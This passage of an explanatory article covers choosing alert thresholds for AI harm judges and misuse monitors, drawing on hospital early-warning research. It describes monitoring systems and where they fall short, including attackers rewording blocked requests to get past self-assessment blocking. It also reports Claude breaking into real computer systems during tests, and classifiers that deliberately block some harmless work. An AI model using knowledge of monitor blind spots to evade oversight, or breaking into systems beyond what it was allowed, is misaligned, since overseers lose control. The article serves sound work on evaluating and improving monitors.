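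The number of false alarms hardly depends on how many conversations are severe. If the developer makes the chatbot safer and severe conversations fall from 1,000 a day to 100, a threshold of 7 still produces 10,089 flags, only 7% fewer than before, and precision drops to 0.9%. The monitor therefore seems to get worse when the chatbot improves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Once real failures had become rare there, a false-positive rate as low as 1% was enough for false alarms to outnumber them.

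For the rarest events, people usually screen in stages. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million. That was too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. If Claude had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that there are no more, since a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

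### How hospitals count alerts

Hospitals have several ways to measure how much work a warning system creates:

- **Alerts per patient-day** is the number of alerts divided by the number of days that patients spent under monitoring.
- **Number needed to evaluate** is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one who is really deteriorating. It equals 1 divided by precision, so in the example above it is 12.1 at a threshold of 7 and 1.8 at a threshold of 9. Some researchers call it the number needed to alert.
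- A **repeat alert** is a further alert about a patient whom the system has already flagged.
- A **refractory period**, or lockout, is a time after an alert during which the system stays silent about that patient.

The number needed to evaluate can omit repeat alerts when researchers count patients instead of alerts. If a system wrongly flags a stable patient every day for ten days, the nurses deal with ten false alarms, but the researchers count only one.

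*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for predicting emergencies, such as resuscitation and unplanned intubation, in a Philadelphia children's intensive care unit with about 100 beds. The researchers trained the model on 550 items from patients' records, then ran it on records from two years of later admissions, covering 60,251 patient-days and 504 emergencies. They compared its alerts with those of the unit's existing rule-based tool.

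| | Emergencies with an alert in the previous 24 hours | Alerts per patient-day |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tool | 38% | 0.10 |
| New model, same number of alerts | 66% | 0.10 |
| New model, same share of emergencies | 38% | 0.03 |
| New model, more sensitive threshold | 80% | 0.20 |

When both systems caught 38% of emergencies, the existing tool's number needed to alert, which counts each admission once, was 1.6 times the model's. The tool produced more than three times as many alerts in total, including repeat alerts for the same admission.

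The last row amounts to about ten alerts per 12-hour shift for the whole unit, assuming hourly predictions and a 12-hour refractory period. At that rate, the 60,251 patient-days would produce roughly 12,000 alerts and catch about 400 emergencies. That is about 30 alerts per emergency caught, although the published number needed to alert is 9.3. The study used old records from one hospital, so it can't show how staff would have responded or what they would have prevented.

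The way researchers count can change the apparent quality of a score even more. Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021), in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, studied the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older relative of the National Early Warning Score. They used records of intensive care patients in San Francisco, about 8% of whom had a "code blue", an emergency call for events such as cardiac arrest. With an alarm threshold of 4, they evaluated the same scores in two ways:

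| | Any alarm during the stay | Alarm within a 12-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 87% |
| False-positive rate | 77% | 30% |
| Precision | 9% | 23% |
| Patients assessed per emergency found | 10.7 | 5.3 |

In the first column, an alarm counts as correct even if the emergency comes a week later, and a patient who never has an emergency counts as a false positive after a single alarm in a long stay. In the second, an alarm counts as correct only in the 12 hours before the emergency, about one nursing shift. For patients without an emergency, Gadhoumi and colleagues drew random 12-hour windows and checked whether an alarm fell inside them. The two columns count alarms differently, but the score is the same. Gadhoumi and colleagues also stress that MEWS was not designed to predict code blues in intensive care, so its poor precision here does not show how well it works in normal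 use.

They also reduced false alarms from 0.19 to 0.08 per patient per hour by calculating the score every two hours from the worst readings, instead of after every new measurement. Sensitivity stayed about the same. The share of scores that set off a false alarm barely changed (19% and 18%), so the improvement came almost entirely from calculating fewer scores. In other studies they cite, lockout periods cut alerts by 55% and 90%.

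If a judge scores a conversation after each of 50 messages, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, a harmless conversation has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Scoring only the finished conversation avoids most of these false alarms but delays the warning. A refractory period, during which further flags are suppressed, removes repeat flags but can also hide a rise from 7 to 10 after the first flag. A sensible rule would still flag a higher score during that period.

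### Alarm fatigue

People with alarm fatigue respond less to alarms because they have heard too many, especially ones that need no action. The "cry-wolf effect" is the part of alarm fatigue caused by false alarms, which make people distrust later ones. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care and cites studies in which more than 80% of alarms needed no clinical response.

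But other studies report far fewer false alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. Both sets of figures can be right, because an alarm can be valid without being actionable. A monitor may correctly report low oxygen that returns to normal before the nurse reaches the bed. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A harm judge can produce the same kind of alarm when it correctly flags attack instructions requested by a company's own security tester. A team should decide whether such flags count as errors before it reports its precision.

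*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* provides direct evidence that nurses often respond poorly to alarms. It recorded what intensive care nurses did when alarms sounded. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Before the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, 61.1% of responses were ineffective, meaning that the nurses silenced the alarm without investigating it, answered late or ignored it. After they received the manual, 53.1% were ineffective.

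That study shows how common poor responses are, but not that false alarms caused them. Nearly 60% of the alarms sounded in morning shifts, when nurses also had to deal with doctors' rounds, procedures and visitors, so some nurses may have been too busy to respond well. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites more direct evidence about false alarms, a finding that fatigue rises as their share of all alarms goes from 30% to 70%. Evidence from outside hospitals is mixed. Rohlfs and colleagues cite a study which found that product warnings can make people more vigilant.

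Like nurses who hear many false alarms, people who review flagged conversations can be tempted to dismiss them. At a precision of 8.3%, a reviewer who closes every case as harmless is right almost 92% of the time. Inattention could also cancel the benefit of a sensitive threshold. In the million-conversation example, a threshold of 7 sends reviewers 900 severe conversations and a threshold of 9 sends them 600. If reviewers recognise all 600 at the higher threshold but miss more than a third of the 900 at the lower one, the lower threshold finds fewer severe conversations and costs ten times as much to review. A company could measure this by adding known severe conversations to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

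### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool's experience shows how much false alarms can be reduced, and how hard it is to tell whether real problems are missed as a result. The company uses 21 model judges, which it calls evaluators, to check its products' responses for problems ranging from mishandling a student in crisis to cutting a text off mid-sentence. Each judge gives a pass or a fail, not a severity score. Analysts review the failed responses and decide whether to change the product, while a separate system handles urgent safety alerts.

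The company said that most of the reported failures were useless. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not confirm. Once, a vendor's upgrade to a judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and analysts had to investigate before they knew that the drop was not due to a change in the product.

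Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. First, for most evaluators they ran the same judge up to five times on a response, stopping at the first passing verdict to keep costs low, and sent the response to analysts only if every run failed it. The system recorded split verdicts separately. Second, they chose the judge model for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best for many questions about tone and writing, and GPT-5.4 for checks of structure and mathematics. Third, they softened many of the rubrics. Under the new wording, judges were to pass a response if the violation was debatable, fail it only if the problem dominated the response, or judge the response as a whole rather than fail it on one checklist item. Under the old rubric for flattery, for example, a response failed if it had three phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections.

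The results come from 2,482 synthetic test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| True flags | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Much of this large reduction has little to do with harm. Two evaluators, one for shallow reasoning and one for telltale signs of AI writing, had produced 61% of the original flags. After the changes, 30 of the 43 true flags were for malformed or cut-off text, which is easy to recognise. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which 13 were true, a precision of 22%. The four evaluators for the most serious failures, including those involving student safety and discrimination, raised only about ten flags in total, too few to estimate their precision.

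The two audits also checked flags differently. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but fixed rules dismissed some of the original 4,002 and may have thrown out some real failures. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results, so precision could be lower on new cases, and lower still in live traffic, where real failures are rarer.

Requiring a unanimous fail reduces false alarms but can also miss many moderately bad responses. Suppose the five runs are independent. A harmless response with a 20% chance of failing each run fails all five only 0.03% of the time. A moderately bad response with an 80% chance of failing each run reaches the analysts only 33% of the time, while a blatant failure with a 99% chance reaches them 95% of the time. If the judge misreads the rubric in the same way on every run, unanimity doesn't remove the false alarm.

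To check that the evaluators still caught severe failures after the changes, the team built a second set of 570 synthetic responses, each with an unmistakable violation. Every evaluator caught all of its cases, but each had only 12 to 79. The true catch rate for such cases could be as low as 73.5% for an evaluator that caught 12 out of 12, and as low as 95.4% for the student safety evaluator, which caught 79 out of 79.

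More cases of the same kind would narrow those ranges but would not show how many real failures the judges miss, which is the main question. The team removed borderline cases from the set, and those are the cases that a softer rubric and a unanimous vote are most likely to let through. A judge that caught every blatant failure but only a third of the moderate ones would still score 100%. The test can therefore show that a judge is broken, but it can't show that a judge misses few failures. Rohlfs and colleagues likewise describe the result as a check on severe cases, not an estimate of recall (another name for sensitivity), and say that the unanimous rule would be wrong for front-line moderation.

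The split verdicts would be a good place to look for missed failures. By reading a random sample of them and another of the responses that passed immediately, analysts could estimate how many real failures the company's judges missed.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment system is closer to the million-conversation example, since it checks ordinary use for misuse and ranks what it finds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm and whether it refused, along with a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. The increase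 is less than 2%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rates as high priority. According to the news report, larger models do much better. In a test of four model sizes at the same false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

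The reference for the 78% is another model, so the figure measures agreement between two AI systems. Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, it catches 624. It may also catch none, some or all of the 200 that the classifier missed, so its true sensitivity lies between 62% and 82%. The lower end seems more likely, because Claude learned the task from a more capable model and, as 凤凰网 notes, misses the same things that model misses. The 1% is also measured against the classifier, so a harmful conversation that self-assessment flags and the classifier passes counts as a false alarm.

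Even if the 1% figure is exactly right, it would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations. Anthropic deals with this partly by looking at accounts instead of single conversations. According to the news report, the system groups the day's flags by organisation each night, and accounts with several high-priority flags go to the safety team.

Grouping flags by user can greatly reduce false alarms while still catching people who repeatedly make harmful requests. Suppose a harmless user has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one flag is 18%, but the chance of three or more is only 0.1%. Someone who makes 20 harmful requests, each with a 78% chance of a flag, is almost certain to get at least three. However, errors about one person are rarely independent. A crime novelist or a security researcher may set off the same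 false alarm every day, so a third flag adds little evidence beyond the first. Grouping also doesn't help catch someone who makes a single dangerous request.

In one case, the system linked more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Cases like this show that the flags can be useful, but precision also depends on how many flags were false alarms.

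Anthropic uses self-assessment to review conversations afterwards rather than to block them. When self-assessment was tested for blocking, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because attackers who see which request was blocked can keep rewording it. Reviewing afterwards also means that harmless users aren't refused when the system is wrong, but it can't stop a dangerous user from receiving an answer.

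### Costs to the people flagged

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly severe, so it matters most to reviewers, while the false-positive rate determines how often harmless users are flagged. Someone who has five harmless conversations a day will set off about 18 false alarms a year at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about one a year at 0.05%. The harm to that person depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged.

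The most immediate harm from a false alarm is a blocked answer. When a student is refused an answer to an ordinary biology question, no reviewer will later correct the mistake. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a way to measure such errors by giving Claude Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects and counting how many its safety classifier blocks. The resulting rate holds only for the classifier as tested, which can change even when the model doesn't, and the rate in ordinary use may differ greatly.

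Human review stops some of these errors from going further, but it intrudes on privacy. This is especially clear with images, since a false alarm about child abuse may lead a stranger to look at a family's holiday photos. A better classifier can reduce this intrusion. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that, in an initial evaluation on images uploaded to ChatGPT, the classifier cut the number of images needing human review by 48% while finding nearly as many abuse images. Precision roughly doubled, consistent with the drop in reviews (1/0.52 is 1.92).

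A suspended account is worse, because the user may lose stored work or a tool that a business depends on. Suppose reviewers in the million-conversation example wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms they read, and each confirmed flag leads to a suspension. A threshold of 7 would then produce about 100 wrongful suspensions a day, and a threshold of 9 would produce about five. The first figure could easily be higher if reviewers get tired. If the company suspended accounts automatically, the figures would be 9,990 and about 500.

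Missed threats and false alarms both carry the highest stakes when the decision is whether to report a user to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports that Anthropic made within about six weeks. In the first case, a user wrote on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September he had not been arrested or charged. In the second, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun.

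Neither case is known to be a false alarm. A company can be right to report a threat even if the person never meant it, and a lack of charges doesn't show that the report was wrong. But Brinsa points out that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral, so users can't know what would lead to a referral, and outsiders can't check whether the company treats similar threats alike.

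## Choosing the threshold

Every threshold implies a view of how much worse it is to miss a severe case than to raise a false alarm, even if the person who set it never made that comparison. In the example of a million conversations a day, lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 finds 300 more severe conversations and causes about 9,490 more false alarms. Better data about the judge would make these numbers more exact, but somebody would still have to decide whether finding the additional severe conversations justifies the additional false alarms.

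### The cost rule

Suppose a conversation has a probability *p* of being severe. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting on the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the action is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

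p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold probability is the lowest chance of severe harm at which acting is worthwhile. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. It rises to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and to 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

This version treats correct decisions as free. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give a fuller rule that includes the costs of true positives (C_TP) and true negatives (C_TN):

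t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

They apply it to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They estimate that 95% of patients with a missed cancer would die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer doctors detect. About 5% of patients who have surgery for a benign tumour would suffer serious complications. With C_TN set to zero, the threshold probability is 5/(5 + 95 − 15), or about 6%, which treats detecting one cancer as worth 16 unnecessary operations.

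For a harm judge, C_TP depends on how much harm a review can still prevent. Suppose every review costs $10 in staff time and lost privacy, and a severe conversation that nobody reviews does $1,000 of harm:

| Share of the harm that a review prevents | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 10% |

A team that reads its flags a week late may therefore need a higher threshold than one that reads them within minutes, even if both use the same judge on the same conversations. (Late reviews can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as teaching the developer what went wrong.)

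The rule needs a probability, so a team has to recalibrate its judge's scores on its own traffic before applying it.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare thresholds in 2006. It subtracts false alarms from correct flags, after converting them at a rate that depends on the threshold probability *t*:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)

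Researchers usually divide the result by the number of cases. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and so has to convert expenses to dollars before subtracting them from income. At a threshold probability of 2%, 49 false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one severe conversation. At 10%, nine do.

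For the million conversations, net benefit comes to:

| Threshold probability | Threshold 7 | Threshold 9 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 696 | 590 | −19,388 |
| About 3.1% | 584 | 584 | about −30,600 |
| 10% | −210 | 544 | −110,000 |

A net benefit of 696 is as good as finding 696 severe conversations with no false alarms. A negative value means the company would be better off without the monitor. At 2%, a threshold of 7 is better than one of 9, but at 10% it does more harm than good, while the threshold of 9 is still useful. The two cases differ only in the value placed on finding severe harm.

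A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside baselines for acting on every case and acting on none, which always has a net benefit of zero. The curves for score thresholds of 7 and 9 cross near 3.1% because that is the share of severe cases among the 9,790 conversations that only the lower threshold flags. Reviewing those conversations is worthwhile for anyone who would review a conversation with a 3.1% chance of severe harm. Flagging everything would be better than a threshold of 7 only for someone willing to accept nearly 10,000 false alarms to find one more severe conversation.

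A team doesn't need to agree on an exact threshold probability to use the curve. In an invented example about prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues compare a risk model with the common practice of taking a biopsy from every man with a raised blood marker. The model has the higher net benefit unless the threshold probability is below 2% or 3%. They plot the curve only up to 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. Nearly everyone whose threshold falls within the reasonable range should therefore prefer the model.

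The method can also account for the burden of running the test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would put through a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracting the inverse of that number from the net benefit per person. Suppose a privacy advocate would let a perfect judge scan at most 2,000 private conversations to find a severe one. The advocate would subtract 1/2,000, or 500 per million conversations, which reduces the net benefit of the threshold of 9 to only 44 per million at a threshold probability of 10%.

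### Other ways to pick a threshold

Many teams use a rule that doesn't mention costs. Each rule still implies something about them, as the choice between 7 and 9 shows:

| Rule | Choice | What it assumes in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden's index | 7 | A miss is as bad as 999 false alarms |
| Fewest errors in total | 9 | A miss is as bad as one false alarm |
| Most sensitive threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 1% | 7 | The number of severe cases doesn't matter |
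| Most sensitive threshold with at most 1,100 reviews a day | 9 | The review team is already the right size |
| Highest threshold with a sensitivity of at least 85% | 7 | Reaching 85% is worth any number of false alarms |

Youden's index is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Choosing the threshold with the highest index is still common in medicine, and *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025) describes the practice as usual. The index gives both rates the same weight, so when severe conversations are rare, it counts a miss much more heavily than a false alarm. With 1,000 severe and 999,000 other conversations, a miss lowers the index by 1/1,000 and a false alarm by 1/999,000, so each miss counts 999 times as much.

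Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this implied ratio always depends on the base rate. If a quarter of patients have a disease, a miss counts as much as three false alarms, but if three quarters have it, a miss counts only a third as much as a false alarm. If a chatbot becomes safer and severe conversations become ten times rarer, each miss counts about ten times as much relative to a false alarm, although the harm from a miss is the same. Smits thinks the index can make sense for screening, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. Reading a flagged conversation is a similarly mild step, but few companies would knowingly accept 999 false alarms to find one more severe case.

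Minimising the total number of errors has the opposite problem. In the example, a judge that flags nothing makes only 1,000 errors, while the threshold of 7 produces 10,090. The default threshold of 0.5 for a calibrated probability is likewise right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Wynants and colleagues found that the ADNEX model makes the fewest errors at a threshold of 31%, where it detects 88% of cancers, compared with 98% at a threshold of 6%.

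A fixed false-positive rate keeps the burden on harmless users predictable. However, as severe harm becomes rarer, lowering the threshold produces more false alarms for each additional severe conversation it catches. Lowering it from 9 to 7 produces about 32 false alarms per additional catch when there are 1,000 severe conversations a day, and about 316 when there are 100.

Review capacity is limited, but a company can increase it. Lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 would take 98 more reviewers, each of whom would find about three additional severe conversations a day. Managers can decide whether finding those conversations is worth a reviewer's daily wages. A team that keeps its workload constant also has to raise its threshold when a wave of attacks produces more high scores, which is when there is the most harm to find.

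### Thresholds in use

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives the reasons for its two main trigger points, 5 for an urgent review and 7 for an emergency one. The designers looked at how well each total predicted death in hospital and how often it occurred. About 5% of patients in a typical acute admissions area score 5 or more. The designers also relied on clinical judgement and pragmatism, and acknowledge that the evidence was far from ideal. They don't state how many false alarms they would accept to catch one deterioration.

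Later data support the trigger at 5 better than the one at 7. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those who first scored 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8, and 27.6% at 9 or more. The death rate about doubled at 5 but rose by only 2 percentage points at 7. But sepsis patients aren't typical of all patients, and faster treatment may have saved some of those with higher scores.

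The Royal College of Physicians did weigh extra work against extra detections when it revised one rule. Under the original score, a single extreme measurement, such as a very slow pulse, also called for an urgent response, even if the total was below 5. An analysis found that this rule increased the workload by 40% compared with using a total of 5 alone, but detected only 3% more bad outcomes. Each extra outcome therefore took about 13 times as many responses as the average one found by the total (40/3). The College downgraded the rule, so a ward doctor now reviews the patient first and decides whether to escalate. The College's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* states that nobody has determined thresholds for action outside hospital.

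Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, describe a two-tier alert in a hospital in Wigan, England. Their model combines vital signs, blood tests and the NEWS2 score. It gives an amber alert at a risk score of 50, for closer monitoring, and a red alert at 80, for emergency treatment. They chose these thresholds on data from 2,577 patients, only 49 of whom died or went to intensive care. A risk score of 20 would have matched NEWS2 at 7, but they wanted fewer false alarms. In live use over the following three months, the results were:

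| Alert | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | 20% | 45% |
| Red | 14% | 60% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 18% | 23% |

The amber alert beats NEWS2 at 9 on both measures, so the model is better when the aim is few false alarms. The study's abstract describes the model's sensitivity as comparable to that of NEWS2, which is hard to reconcile with 14% against 38%. By these figures, NEWS2 at 7 has a sensitivity 18 percentage points higher than amber's, but raises about ten false alarms for each extra case it catches. A hospital that would accept more than ten false alarms per extra case should prefer NEWS2 at 7 to the amber alert alone. Joshi and colleagues mainly recommend using the two together. In a longer evaluation, their model also outperformed NEWS2 at 7 when they lowered the model's threshold to 20, so the low sensitivity of the amber and red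 alerts results largely from where they set the thresholds.

The way the study counts misses also affects these figures. An alert 12 to 24 hours before a deterioration counts as a hit, but a reading without an alert in that period doesn't count as a miss. Suppose a hospital takes 100 readings in that period and 100 in the last 12 hours, and the model alerts on 10 of the first and 20 of the second. Under the study's rule there are 30 hits and 80 misses, for a sensitivity of 27%. Counting every reading without an alert as a miss would give 15%, and using only the last 12 hours would give 20%. The researchers applied the same rule to NEWS2, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either figure alone.

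The red alert's precision later fell. It was 39% over a longer period, up to September 2025, and because that period includes the first three months, precision in the later months must have been below 39%. The precision of NEWS2 at a threshold of 7 also fell, from 16% to 11%, perhaps partly because deteriorations had become rarer.

Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests, which it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers should block clearly criminal uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as testing a client's defences by breaking in. They allow many lower-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, but still block a large fraction. Ordinary debugging should pass, but the classifiers block some of it as part of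 the margin.

Under the cost rule, a larger margin means a lower threshold probability, which is reasonable if one successful attack does far more damage than one refusal. But if the classifier stops a defender from finding a flaw, an attacker may find it first, so C_FP should include the damage from attacks the defender would have prevented. Anthropic gives no figure for the ratio it uses.

Benchmarks build in cost ratios as well. BELLS, which Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, describe, ranks systems that detect harmful prompts. Half of its score comes from detection, split equally between direct requests and jailbreaks, and half from avoiding false positives:

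BELLS score = ¼ × detection of jailbreaks + ¼ × detection of direct requests + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

If sensitivity is the average of the two detection rates, this equals (1 + Youden's index)/2. The score therefore has the same hidden dependence on the base rate. Two systems from the published results show what can happen when harm is rare. The last two columns assume a million prompts, of which 500 are harmful direct requests and 500 are harmful jailbreaks:

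| System | BELLS score | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.839 | 0.7% | 685 | 6,993 |
| NeMo | 0.820 | 18.9% | 829 | 188,811 |

The scores differ by only 0.019, but NeMo raises 27 times as many false alarms. A 50% weight on false positives is far too lenient for such traffic. This weighting can also hide a serious gap in detection. LLM Guard, a specialised detector, caught 79.9% of one type of harmful prompt and 0.2% of the other, and still scored 0.700 because it had no false positives. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind BELLS, explains the weights as a balance between detection and precision. It also argues that missing harmful content is much riskier than an occasional false alarm in safety-critical settings, so a company in such a setting would need different weights.

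Husain and Saha tested default thresholds directly. They had six decision models estimate the chance that an apartment-leasing agent had made an error in each of 100 recorded sessions. They compared the default threshold of 0.50 with one tuned for each model to maximise F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (number flagged + number truly severe)

In their test, "truly severe" means that the session contained an error. They also argue that an automatic alert should have at least 80% precision and 80% sensitivity. Three of the models could meet both minimums. Tuning helped these three less than it helped Liquid d1 and Clef Flash, two of the models that couldn't.

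Maximising F1 also implies a cost ratio. Flagging one more case with probability *p* of being positive adds 2*p* to F1's numerator, on average, and 1 to its denominator, so F1 rises only if *p* is more than half the current F1. For a model with an F1 of 0.80, that means flagging only cases with a probability above 40%, which treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio may suit a judge that checks whether a leasing agent failed to book a viewing, but it would be a poor choice for one that looks for users in danger.

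### Problems with judge scores

A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 offers very few possible thresholds. Suppose that, in the million-conversation example, 200 of the 1,990 conversations that score exactly 8 are severe, and 100 of the 7,800 that score exactly 7:

| Threshold | Flags | Severe conversations found | Net benefit at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10,890 | 900 | 696 |
| 8 | 3,090 | 800 | 753 |
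| 9 | 1,100 | 600 | 590 |

At a threshold probability of 2%, a cutoff score of 8 is better than both cutoffs considered earlier. But lowering the cutoff by one point multiplies the number of flags by about three, so no cutoff matches the capacity of a team that can read 5,000 conversations a day. The team could read everything scored 8 or above and a random quarter of the 7s. That would find about 25 additional severe conversations and show how often conversations scored 7 are severe, so the team could check whether its cutoff was still right.

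Round numbers cause a related problem. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) looks for sudden changes in hospital patients' risk of death near common treatment thresholds. In intensive care records, the risk rises with creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, until about 3.5 mg/dL, a cut-off in two widely used risk scores. Above that level the risk falls, even though the patients' kidneys are in worse condition, probably because these patients get more aggressive treatment. This suggests that some patients below the cut-off would benefit from such treatment too. The records are observational, so other differences between the patients could contribute to the fall in risk.

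A company can look for the same pattern around its own threshold. If coding sessions that score 6 cost more to repair than flagged sessions that score 7, engineers are probably preventing damage in the flagged sessions, and some of the 6s may be worth reviewing too.

Small test sets make it hard to choose a threshold well. If a judge catches 18 of 20 severe cases, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best also overstates the judge's performance, because the best result is usually partly luck. Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation, which means choosing the threshold on four fifths of the cases, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. This gives a fairer estimate, but the estimate is still imprecise when the test set is small. If 30 of 100 sessions contain errors,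 each fifth has about six of them, and one extra miss lowers the sensitivity in that fifth by 17 percentage points.

Synthetic cases can fail to identify a threshold. If a model writes blatant violations that all score 9 or 10 and harmless replies that all score 1 to 3, every threshold from 4 to 9 gives a perfect result. The team then has to guess, even though the choice could change its workload by a large factor in real traffic.

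A new version of the judge can change which conversations are flagged, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose an update lowers every score by one level, a smaller shift than the largest one Sunkavalli measured between versions. A threshold of 7 now flags only the conversations that used to score 8 or more. The queue shrinks from 10,890 to 3,090, and precision rises from 8% to 26%. Reviewers would probably welcome the change, but the team would miss another 100 severe conversations every day. To prevent this, a team can record the judge version and rubric alongside the threshold, and treat the threshold as invalid when either changes.

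Several tiers need several thresholds, because the cost of a false alarm depends on the action:

| Action | Acceptable mistakes | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model rereads the conversation | 999 for each correct action | 0.1% |
| A person reads it | 49 for each correct action | 2% |
| The company suspends the account automatically | 1 for every 4 correct actions | 80% |

In the illustrative million-conversation case, only 55% of conversations that score 9 or more are severe. The judge's scores alone would therefore not justify automatic suspension, unless the 10s were much more reliable than the 9s. A higher tier should also be judged by how much more harm it prevents than the tier below it. If a person will read the conversation within an hour, an automatic suspension prevents only the harm during that hour, which raises the threshold for suspension further.

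*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a study of deaths in neurocritical care, gives a medical example. Nearly 70% of the patients its model classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. The model had a positive net benefit, but the researchers warn doctors not to use its threshold as a reason to limit treatment, because a false prediction of death could lead them to give up on a patient too early.

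A team can also send cases to a person when judges disagree, as Clegg, Hawkins and Habli (2025) propose for critical cases with several evaluators in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*. If two judges give a conversation 3 and 9, their mean of 6 falls below a threshold of 7, even though one of them rated it very serious.

### Who sets the cost ratio

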